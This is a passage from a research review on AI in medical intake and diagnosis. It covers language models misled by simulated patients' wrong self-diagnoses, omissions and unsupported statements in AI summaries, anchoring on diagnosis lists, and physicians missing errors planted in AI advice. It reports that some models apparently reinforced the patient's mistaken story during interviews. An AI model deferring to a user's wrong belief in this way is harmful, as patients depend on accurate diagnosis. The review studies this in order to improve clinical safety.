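Many patients arrive with a diagnosis in mind. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested how this affects language models. They had GPT-4o mini play the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each tested model talked with the simulated patient for three rounds, then picked one of four answers.

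In the standard version, the patient gave a full and balanced account. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, emphasized what supported it and played down the rest. The conversation still included the facts against that answer, so a careful listener could have found the right one.

All six models became less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell the least, by 7 percentage points, from 72.8% to 65.8%. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-4o mini fell by 22 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell by 39 points to 25.0%, no better than guessing.

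The patient's theory accounted for 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors and 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the 33% expected by chance, since each case had three wrong answers. That baseline is too low because they had given the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which would probably attract more than a third of the errors anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because the cases were the same in both versions.

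The researchers then tried several remedies. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's score, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about patient bias helped some models and hurt others, as did telling them to separate objective from subjective information first. Making the models' output less random gave no consistent benefit and lowered the weakest Gemini model's score by 13 points.

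Having a second model, o1-mini, give the final answer from the finished conversation worked much better. Accuracy with the biased patient rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Much of this gain may come from using a stronger model, since o1-mini alone scored 85.1% with the biased patient.

Accuracy fell 10 to 21 points below that last figure, to between 64% and 76%, when o1-mini read conversations that other models had conducted. The final judge was the same, so the drop probably came from the interviews. Zuo and colleagues suspect that the weaker models reinforced the patient's story during the interviews. A physician who reads a transcript faces the same problem, but can at least question the patient again.

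The experiment is limited by its models, which date from 2024 or earlier, and by its simulated patients, who never wavered and used phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". Zuo and colleagues think they may have overestimated the effect. But real people also leave facts out, as Bean and colleagues' participants did, which could make the effect larger.

### What goes wrong in the summary

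The most detailed error counts come from summaries of existing medical notes. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 condense the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco from about 800 words each to about 235. Emergency doctors in training found that 47% of the summaries left out a relevant fact, 42% contained an unsupported statement and 10% contradicted the note. A third of the GPT-4 summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of those written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

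The 42% is probably too high for an intake summary. Of the 48 unsupported statements, 15 filled in words that the hospital had blacked out for privacy. Another 27 concerned follow-up, medication plans or advice on when to return, which an intake summary mostly doesn't contain, and only one contained an invented symptom.

The missing facts are more relevant, because about a third of the 64 were things a patient could have reported, such as symptoms, medicines and past illnesses. One summary left out an earlier pulmonary embolism, and another left out the patient's use of oestrogen, which raises the risk of clots. In a case like Ruth's, either fact could change the decision.

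An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, and only three errors reached 4, the level for possible permanent harm. In the worst case, GPT-4 filled a blacked-out passage with "vertigo, likely due to a stroke" for a patient who had a migraine. In the other two, it left out a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, also tested GPT-4 and found that only 1.47% of sentences were unsupported. This rate is closer to Williams and colleagues' than it looks, because Williams and colleagues counted whole summaries rather than sentences. GPT-4 wrote notes on 25 mock primary care consultations under 18 different set-ups, for a total of 450 notes averaging 29 sentences. Doctors found 191 unsupported sentences. If these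 had fallen at random, about one note in three would have contained at least one. Such differences in what is counted probably explain part of the range in published rates, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, puts at 1.47% to 61.6%.

Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of the unsupported sentences as major, compared with 17% of the sentences missing from the notes, and concluded that unsupported statements are more likely to cause harm. That follows from their data for any single error, but missing sentences were so much more common that they included 286 major errors, compared with 84 among the unsupported sentences. The count of 286 may be somewhat inflated because a patient can spread one fact over several sentences.

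Nearly a third of the unsupported sentences were negations that contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Another tenth got a cause wrong.

Error counts varied widely with the set-up, even though the model stayed the same. When Asgari and colleagues, who were refining prompts for their own product, had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, major unsupported sentences rose from 4 with an earlier set-up to 25 across the 25 notes. A different prompt, which asked for all important negatives and told the model to write "unknown" where information was lacking, cut major missing sentences from 24 to 10. Readers can therefore infer little about a particular product from an error rate reported for GPT-4.

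Doctors who use such software themselves also complain more about missing facts than about false ones. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians in San Diego who tested a GPT-4 tool on recent patient records. Across 147 summaries, the physicians reported missing information 46 times and false information 5 times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another described a "severe" narrowing of the aortic valve as "moderate". Some information was missing because this early version of GPT-4 could read only a few notes at once, a limit that newer models have largely removed.

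In some studies, wrong or unsupported statements outnumber missing facts. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes software that recorded simulated medication histories from video. Out of 2,160 items, it got 36 wrong and left out 10. One of the wrong entries recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". The camera helped reduce omissions, and the format may have too, since a medication history has a set place for each dose and allergy. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, reviewers found 19 unsupported statements, 10 of them major, and one missing fact.

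Software also gets wrong when things happened. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) tested a system that uses language models to turn mental health records into timelines. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors, with at least one in 50 of the 52 notes. Many were probably harmless, such as a date range that was too broad. But Chen and colleagues report that models summarising long records have trouble separating past illnesses from current symptoms. That mistake can put a childhood illness at the top of a patient's current problem list.

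There is less evidence on intake summaries. In *PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o interviewed researchers who acted out ten invented cases. The interviews produced 30 summaries with a median length of 148 words. Physicians rated them 3.88 out of 5 for completeness, and longer summaries scored higher. These ratings don't measure how many facts were missing or whether any of them mattered.

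### Why a missing fact is harder to notice

An omission is harder for a doctor to catch than a false statement, which can be checked against other evidence. Ruth's summary wrongly reports swelling in both legs, and her doctor could find that mistake by looking at her legs. The summary also leaves out the flight, so to notice the gap, the doctor would have to think of travel without being prompted, which is work the summary was supposed to save.

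Even a doctor who notices that the summary doesn't mention travel can't tell why. Perhaps the software never asked about travel, or Ruth said she hadn't travelled, or she mentioned the flight and the software left it out. The doctor can find out only by checking the transcript or asking Ruth. A summary that listed "recent travel: not asked" would at least make the gap visible.

Kahl and colleagues also consider missing information harder to detect than false information. If they are right, their 46 reports probably understate the problem, even though their physicians were deliberately looking for faults. Developers are now building software, such as *OmitEHR* (2026), to find missing facts.

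Missing facts are also difficult for researchers to assess, because a good summary leaves most things out and someone has to decide what should have been included. Reviewers in the San Francisco study initially agreed less often about missing facts than about unsupported statements, though agreement was above 90% for both. *CARE* (2026) reports that clinicians agreed less about which missing facts were important in notes on short visits than in summaries of hospital stays. Intake summaries are more like the notes on short visits.

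### How notes written by people compare

Doctors leave things out and get things wrong too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) offers the most direct comparison. In it, 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or the software had written them. The software's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82. Individual errors were about equally serious in both, but the software made more of them, so its summaries had a higher overall potential for harm, 0.84 against 0.36 on a seven-point scale, though both scores are low.

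Other comparisons found smaller differences between software and clinicians. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries, each with one written by software and one by a physician. The software's summaries were less complete but about as correct. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the software's. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the software's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In one of the 11, the software attributed a higher dose of diabetes medicine to worsening control, when the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose.

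Asgari and colleagues argue that their best set-ups beat human note-takers, citing an earlier estimate of one error and four missing facts per human-written note. But they compare that estimate with only the major errors in their set-ups' notes. With minor errors included, one of their two best set-ups left out 84 sentences across 25 notes, or about 3.4 per note, which is not far from the four missing facts in the human estimate.

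All of these comparisons involve notes that doctors write after seeing the patient or reading the record. Automated intake more often replaces a receptionist's line in the appointment book or a nurse's brief triage note, and few studies have counted errors in those. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient's and the physician's descriptions of the main complaint disagreed in 32.6% of cases. Patients typically named two symptoms and physicians one. The 32.6% is not an error rate, since a physician may have good reason to put the more urgent problem first.

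## How an early label or diagnosis list steers the physician

Misleading intake notes predate intake software. In the emergency departments of Veterans Affairs, the US health system for former soldiers, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit before the doctor sees the patient. For a patient who is out of breath, the nurse might type "SOB" (shortness of breath) or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) used this difference to look for anchoring among doctors treating real patients. These doctors faced nearly the same choice as Ruth's doctor, between heart failure and a clot in the lung.

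### Three letters in a triage note

The study covers 108,019 visits to 104 emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients who had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure and came in short of breath. The nurse mentioned heart failure in the note for 4.1% of the visits. The researchers compared patients who saw the same doctor and adjusted for age, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and other recorded risks.

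When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested 8.8% of patients for a lung clot, against 13.4% when it didn't. They also ordered those tests 15.5 minutes later, at about 90 minutes after arrival instead of 75. They ordered the blood test that helps confirm heart failure more often (78.0% against 71.1%). During the visit, they diagnosed a clot in 0.08% of the labelled patients and 0.23% of the others. Within 30 days, however, the totals were 1.2% and 1.1%, a difference well within chance. Clots seem to have been equally common in both groups, but doctors found them later in the labelled patients.

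In the raw counts, doctors eventually found clots in 43 labelled patients, 2 of them (5%) during the emergency visit. They found clots in 1,081 other patients, 231 of them (21%) during the visit. After adjustment, the difference comes to only about 7 late diagnoses in 4,392 labelled visits over eight years. Ly and colleagues think anchoring accounts for a small part of delayed diagnosis overall, and they don't know whether the delays hurt anyone.

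Patients who received the label differed from those who didn't. They had been hospitalised for heart failure more often in the previous year (0.9 times on average, against 0.5), and fewer of them had a racing heart or low oxygen. Adjustment accounts for those differences but not for anything missing from the database. For example, the nurse may know that a patient comes in every few months with the same problem, or the doctor may see swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure but wasn't recorded in the data. The patient may also tell both the nurse and the doctor "it's my heart failure again", in which case the nurse's note only repeats what the doctor hears directly.

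The 30-day figures help test the first two explanations. If the nurse's knowledge or the swollen legs had correctly indicated that a group of patients was less likely to have a clot, doctors should have found fewer clots in that group by the end of the month. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of about a fifth at most, while testing fell by a third. Sound clinical information could therefore explain part of the drop in testing, but probably not all of it. This reasoning assumes that any clot doctors found within the month was already there on the day of the visit.

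The figures can't show which cue misled the doctors, though. A doctor swayed by the patient's own account would leave the same pattern in the records as one swayed by the note. There is some evidence that patients' accounts have this effect. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) discusses an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient shifted physicians' own diagnoses. With intake software, the patient's theory can reach the doctor first in the summary and then from the patient, so that the repetition looks like confirmation.

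### Experiments that change only the label

*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of a label by having physicians and medical students assess a talking mannequin with the symptoms of a heart attack. The mannequin said his family doctor had told him to go to hospital urgently. In the control version, the doctor had called it a medical emergency, and in another version, a pulmonary embolism. The rest of the script was the same, but participants who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four.

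Twenty of 21 physicians recognised the heart attack in the control version, and 15 of 23 did so after hearing the wrong diagnosis. Six of the eight who then missed it repeated the family doctor's diagnosis of embolism. The students' accuracy fell much further, from 48 of 52 to 14 of 52. A third group of students heard the correct diagnosis, but it could hardly improve their accuracy because nearly all the students in the control group were already right.

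The physicians who heard "embolism" asked about as many questions as the others but looked for different things. More of them examined the patient's legs (35% against 5%) and ordered the blood test for clots (52% against 17%), and fewer gave nitroglycerine, a drug for heart pain (21% against 76%). Even so, 21 of the 23 either named the heart attack or ordered an electrocardiogram, the heart tracing that would probably have revealed it. Only 28 of the 52 misled students did either. The researchers stopped the physician part at about half its planned size because the difference was already clear, and trials that stop early for that reason tend to overstate the effect.

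A similar experiment on paper found no such drop. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six referral letters each, two with a correct suggested diagnosis, two with a wrong one and two with none. The 39 interns analysed scored an average of 0.57 out of 1 with a correct suggestion, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none. Chance could explain these differences. The interns considered fewer alternative diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether correct or wrong, an average of 1.4 or 1.5 instead of 1.85.

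Staal and colleagues suggest that beginners resist a wrong suggestion better because they reason more deliberately. That seems inconsistent with the mannequin trial, in which the least experienced participants' performance fell the most. The difference in format seems a likelier explanation. The interns had the whole case and no time limit, whereas participants in the mannequin trial learned only what they asked about. A wrong label may do most of its harm by influencing which questions the doctor asks. If so, experiments that provide a complete written case will tend to understate the danger in a real consultation.

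Yet some written cases do show a large gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (2024), Staal, Alsma and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 residents (doctors in specialist training) as they read 12 cases, each with a suggested diagnosis said to come from a colleague. The residents diagnosed 57% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Every case carried a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from right suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones misleading.

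Residents rejected the suggestion and found the right diagnosis in only 22 of the 110 usable readings with a wrong suggestion. Eye tracking showed that in those 22 they spent 6.3 seconds on the facts that pointed to the right diagnosis, compared with about 4 seconds otherwise. They also spent longer on the whole case, 86 seconds compared with about 70. Looking longer may have led them to the answer, or those who knew the disease may have recognised the telling facts and lingered on them. Their confidence averaged between 64% and 67% whether they were right or wrong, so a supervisor will learn very little by asking a misled resident "are you sure?"

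Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, found that a run of correct suggestions did not make residents accept more wrong ones. The study used 38 residents and eight written cases. Half of the residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. Four cases in one sitting are a weak substitute for months of working with software that is mostly right, so doctors may still grow careless with such software over time.

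Researchers usually call this anchoring, but Martínez and Martínez argue that some of it may be confirmation bias, in which the doctor adopts a hypothesis and then looks for evidence that supports it. Most experiments can't separate the two because they don't record what the doctor suspected before the suggestion arrived. The leg examinations in the mannequin trial look more like a search guided by a hypothesis. They were reasonable, because a doctor who hears "embolism" ought to check for one, but they became a problem when they replaced questions about the heart.

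### When the software supplies the list

A triage note usually gives one label, whereas AI Monshin gives a written history and a list of ten diagnoses, and the list may steer the physician separately from the history. Harada and colleagues tried to isolate the list's effect. They gave 22 physicians the vital signs and AI Monshin histories of 16 real patients, all admitted to the hospital within 24 hours of an outpatient visit. Half of the physicians also saw the ten diagnoses. The physicians had no other information about the patients, and had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses.

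The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight. The list made almost no difference overall, but that result combines two effects that seem to oppose each other.

| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% (74 of 88) | 72.7% (64 of 88) |
| List missed it | 30.7% (27 of 88) | 38.6% (34 of 88) |
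| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

Neither of the two differences was statistically significant. Taken at face value, though, they give a rule for when such a list is worth showing. A right list adds 10 correct answers in every 88, and a wrong list takes away 7. If *p* is the share of patients for whom the list contains the right diagnosis, the list helps on balance only when

*p* × 10/88 > (1 − *p*) × 7/88

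which works out at *p* greater than 7/17, or about 41%. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, a list that was right 70% of the time would add about 56 correct diagnoses, one that was right half the time would add 17, and one that was right 30% of the time would lose 22.

The published figures behind the threshold are slightly inconsistent. The totals imply 65 correct answers without the list in the first row, instead of the 64 reported, which would move the threshold to 44%. Chance creates far more uncertainty. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent puts the effect of a right list between just below zero and a gain of 23 percentage points, and the effect of a wrong list between a gain of 6 points and a loss of 22. The true threshold could therefore be close to zero or far above one half.

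The rule also gives every diagnosis equal weight. If losing a correct diagnosis because of a wrong list does twice as much harm as gaining one does good, the threshold rises to 58%. That weighting may well be right for a patient like Ruth. Her list contained the embolism in eighth place, so the trial would have classed it as correct even though heart failure was at the top.

### What the physicians without the list got wrong

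Physicians who never saw the list were right 72.7% of the time in cases where it contained the correct diagnosis, but only 38.6% of the time in the eight cases where it didn't. This 34-point gap is the largest in the table and three times the apparent benefit of seeing a correct list. The cases the software missed were also harder for physicians working without it.

The cases the software missed may have been hard for anyone, or the software may have taken a poor history, which then distorted its ranking of diagnoses and misled the people who read the history. The case descriptions include examples consistent with each explanation. The software missed a heart attack in a 68-year-old man who complained of a cough, diarrhoea and loss of appetite, which many doctors would also miss. It also missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old woman with fever and a cough, which are typical symptoms, and this suggests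 a problem with the interview or the ranking.

Harada and colleagues conclude that the quality of the history may matter more than the diagnosis list. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it, because all 22 physicians read the same histories. To test it, researchers would need a clinician to question the same patients again and then compare how well other physicians did with each version. The answer matters for safety because some designs withhold the list as a safeguard, which would not correct a bad history.

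Physicians who saw the list made omission errors in 14 of the 88 answers where it contained the right diagnosis (15.9%). Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses 24 times. The list therefore seems to have prevented some misses, and most of the 14 would probably have happened without it.

Physicians accepted wrong suggestions (commission errors) in 14.8% of answers. The rate was highest among interns, at 25%, and lowest among senior physicians, at 9.4%. These rates don't show how many of the errors the list caused.

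In a second analysis of the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) counted how many of the physicians' 975 diagnoses matched something on the software's list. The share was 70.2% among physicians who saw the list and 55.1% among those who didn't. The 15-point difference is a fair measure of how much seeing the list shifted physicians' diagnoses towards it, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

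The list influenced physicians just as strongly when it did not include the correct diagnosis. In those cases, 56.1% of the diagnoses written by physicians who had the list were incorrect ones that appeared on it, compared with 39.9% for physicians who did not have it. Some participants said they had felt the list was wrong in certain cases. Physicians did follow wrong lists less often than correct ones, which partly supports this account.

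The list changed many diagnoses but barely affected accuracy, partly because the effects of right and wrong lists roughly cancelled out and partly because physicians had three slots for diagnoses. The list raised the share of diagnoses that matched it by 10 points in the first slot and by 18 or 19 points in the second and third. A wrong third diagnosis doesn't displace a correct first one, so it didn't lower the accuracy score. In a clinic, an extra wrong diagnosis may lead to an unnecessary test or have no effect, while a wrong first diagnosis determines the treatment.

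### The same kind of tool with real patients

Unlike studies in which physicians read a case for two minutes, a pilot trial in Geneva included the patient and the examination, though not the tests. *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With an Automated Medical History–Taking Device* (Schwitzguebel, Jeckelmann and colleagues, 2019) reports on 59 patients who came to an outpatient emergency unit with problems of the limbs, back or chest wall. The researchers randomly assigned 18 residents to work with or without DIAANA, a program that questions the patient on a tablet. In the DIAANA group, the resident read a printed history and a list of possible diagnoses before talking to the patient. A senior physician who did not see the printout drew up the reference list of diagnoses.

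Residents with the software's printout named 75% of the senior physician's diagnoses, compared with 59% for those without it. Nearly all the benefit came in cases with three or more plausible diagnoses, and in simpler cases the groups differed by only 3 points. The software by itself listed 73% of the reference diagnoses, but also about five wrong ones per patient. The residents dropped 10% of its correct suggestions and adopted 21% of the incorrect ones.

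The 21% did not affect the main result, because the trial scored how many of the reference diagnoses a resident found and did not penalize wrong ones. A resident who copied the whole list would have scored well. The result is good evidence that a pre-visit printout leads doctors to consider more diagnoses, but little evidence about whether they settle on the right one. The senior physician made all the treatment decisions without the printout, so no mistake in it could affect treatment. The residents without the software were also more experienced than those with it, and Schwitzguebel had helped to develop the software.

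In a larger follow-up, *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With a Digital Health History Device*, Healey, Schwitzguebel and Spechbach (2025) tested a revised version of the software with 101 patients in Geneva and found a smaller effect. The scores were 79.3% with the software and 70.5% without it. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.13), and it became significant only after adjustment for the number of diagnoses and the doctors' experience and skill. The researchers didn't randomise the patients. They recruited the control group first, in early 2019, and the others months later, some of them during the pandemic, so much else could have changed in the meantime.

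Neither Geneva study had a group that received the history without the list, so the benefit could come from either one.

For ordinary care, the best evidence is *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, the Japanese study of 146 AI Monshin users who were hospitalized soon afterward. The software's list contained the final diagnosis for half (69) of the 138 patients who had one. That is slightly above the 41% threshold, which suggests a small benefit at best. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 7.2% of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis and 15.9% of those whose list didn't. The difference could be chance. Like the gap among the physicians without a list, it could also arise because hard cases are difficult for both software and doctors.

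Doctors made 11 errors in patients whose list had missed the right diagnosis, and the wrong diagnosis they chose was on the list in only three. It ranked fourth in two of these cases and tenth in the other, the woman with the pulmonary embolism. The study reports four commission errors among such patients, all made by trainees, but one of the four patients, the man with diverticular bleeding, did have the right diagnosis on his list.

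In the other eight cases, the mistake did not come from the list. Three of these patients left with a diagnosis of upper respiratory infection when one had an infected bile duct, one an inflamed gallbladder and one a lung disease. A list can still fail a doctor by omitting the disease that would have prompted another question, and counts of commission errors don't include such omissions.

These patients came from the hospital that supplied the trial's written histories, and from much the same period. Physicians with a wrong list named the right diagnosis in 31% of answers in the trial, while 84% of clinic patients with a wrong list had no diagnostic error. The two numbers measure different things, since the clinic reviewers judged whether the doctor had missed an opportunity at the first visit, and a doctor can do everything properly without reaching the diagnosis that day. Even so, examining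 and testing patients probably offset much of the effect of a wrong list. The size of this effect can't be determined from the study, which also leaves out anyone who went home with a wrong diagnosis and was never admitted to the hospital.

### Suggestions before the first question

A separate set of experiments with general practitioners (GPs) tested when a list should appear. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 GPs to work through nine simulated patients online, requesting whatever information they wanted. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. A second group committed to a diagnosis first, then saw a list of diagnoses they had not yet ruled out. A third group had no list.

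GPs given the early list diagnosed 69% of cases correctly, compared with 65% for those given the late list and 63% for those given none. Only the early list was significantly better than none. The researchers think doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds and interpret what they hear through them, so a late suggestion has to change an opinion they have already settled on. The early list didn't make GPs ask for more information.

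The same reasoning predicts that an early list will do more harm when it is wrong, but the experiment measured only the benefit because every list included the right diagnosis. If the gain is 6 points, as in this experiment, and the loss from a wrong list is 8 points, as in the Japanese trial, the list would need to be right in about 57% of cases to break even. That figure mixes different doctors and different kinds of list, so it is no more reliable than the 41%, but it shows how easily the break-even rate changes.

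The lists also differed from the kind an intake tool produces. They contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds so that the GP would read them. They reminded the GP of everything worth considering, without singling out one diagnosis the way a ranked list does.

*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) reports a more realistic follow-up, in which actors played the patients. Each of 34 GPs saw six patients using their usual records system and, on a later day, six others using a version that showed diagnostic suggestions as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, with no significant increase in tests or consultation length. The GPs' certainty also rose, from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10, though they were still wrong in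 about four consultations out of ten.

A list of suggested diagnoses may reassure doctors simply by including the one they already have in mind. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* raises this possibility and describes an experiment in which researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list to see whether family physicians became less certain. If so, a longer list is more likely to reassure a doctor, because it is more likely to include the doctor's own diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis is correct.

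Newer systems are designed to reduce anchoring by showing their reasoning. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a system for patients and physicians that combines language models with a structured database of medical knowledge. It reports no noticeable anchoring across 12 scenario cases and attributes this to the evidence displayed alongside each diagnosis. Physicians also trusted the system's correct diagnoses more than its incorrect ones, which is encouraging because 19 of the 36 diagnoses they rated were wrong. But 12 scenarios are too few to rule out an effect of the size that Harada and colleagues measured. The studies discussed next planted errors in a chatbot's advice and found that physicians often followed it.

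Doctors also choose when to look at the software's list. In the Japanese trial, most residents and senior physicians said they had worked out their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns had turned to it soon after reading the history. Harada and colleagues found that 79% of the interns' diagnoses matched the list when they could see it and 53% when they couldn't. For senior physicians the figures were 64% and 56%, a difference that chance could explain. Reading the list early may have led the interns to follow it, or they may have turned to it early because they had fewer ideas of their own. Only three interns had the list, so the contrast with senior physicians may also reflect how those three individuals work.

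## How often clinicians miss errors in AI-written text

To measure how many errors clinicians miss, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they deliberately add errors to AI-written text, give it to clinicians and count how many go unnoticed. In Ruth's case, an experimenter would change "left calf" to "both legs" in an accurate summary, show it to 20 doctors and count those who treated her for heart failure. This estimates the second share in the formula for harmful propagation, the share of consequential errors that the clinician misses.

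The miss rate a study finds depends on how obvious the planted errors are, how many there are, and what the researchers count as a miss. Researchers usually plant far more errors than a clinic would see, because an experiment with one error in 200 texts would need a great many doctors. The definition of a miss matters because an error can stay in the text without affecting the decision. A doctor might leave "both legs" in the summary, for example, but still examine Ruth and order the right scan.

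### Wrong advice for trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

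Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with no planted error. If the errors lowered performance only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the score and 37 points on the first-choice diagnosis. Each physician would then have made about one extra wrong diagnosis across the three flawed cases. Doubling may overstate the loss, because a physician who noticed one planted error might have distrusted correct advice in the next case, which would also have lowered the average.

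However, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice is unlikely to have misled the rest, who didn't read it. If the whole loss fell on those who did, they lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis without ChatGPT can score lower in the flawed group than with correct advice, even if the wrong advice didn't mislead them. Harada and colleagues' trial of AI Monshin did include physicians with no list, and those given a wrong list scored about 8 points lower than them, with wide uncertainty.

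The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it clearly didn't stop the physicians from missing errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with the same format, found that warning signals beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Replies that physicians sent to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a more routine task, answering patient messages. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington to respond to 18 simulated messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises the study.

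Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated diabetic ketoacidosis in a child as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average a physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that checks only whether its doctors edit AI text would mistake those physicians for careful reviewers.

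After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient a flawed one. Asking doctors whether a tool seems safe is therefore a poor way to learn whether they catch its errors.

Two of the errors were false or outdated statements and two were failures to recognise an emergency. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught these omissions at about the same rate as the factual errors. This seems to count against the view that missing facts are harder to notice, though two errors of each kind are too few to settle much. The drafts also left out a medical judgement rather than a fact, and the physicians had the patient's message to prompt it. Ruth's doctor has no such prompt, because the summary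 doesn't mention a flight.

The simulation also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies without AI drafts. Some of the 15 physicians who didn't flag the child's ketoacidosis might have missed it even without a draft, although the draft's confident paragraph about stomach viruses probably made it harder to recognize.

Practicing doctors can ignore such drafts, and mostly do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Doctors also sometimes add what a draft misses. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but her physician deleted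 that and asked whether she could be pregnant.

### Edited text that still contains errors

Hospitals have more data on how much doctors edit AI text than on which errors they catch. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared two versions of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay, for 100 stays at NYU Langone, a New York health system. One version came from the patient's own clinicians and the other from software built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

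Ten residents edited the AI version and the clinicians' version without knowing which was which. They spent 10 minutes reading the patient's record and then had 3 minutes to improve each text. They changed 31.5% of the characters in the AI version and 44.8% in the clinicians' version.

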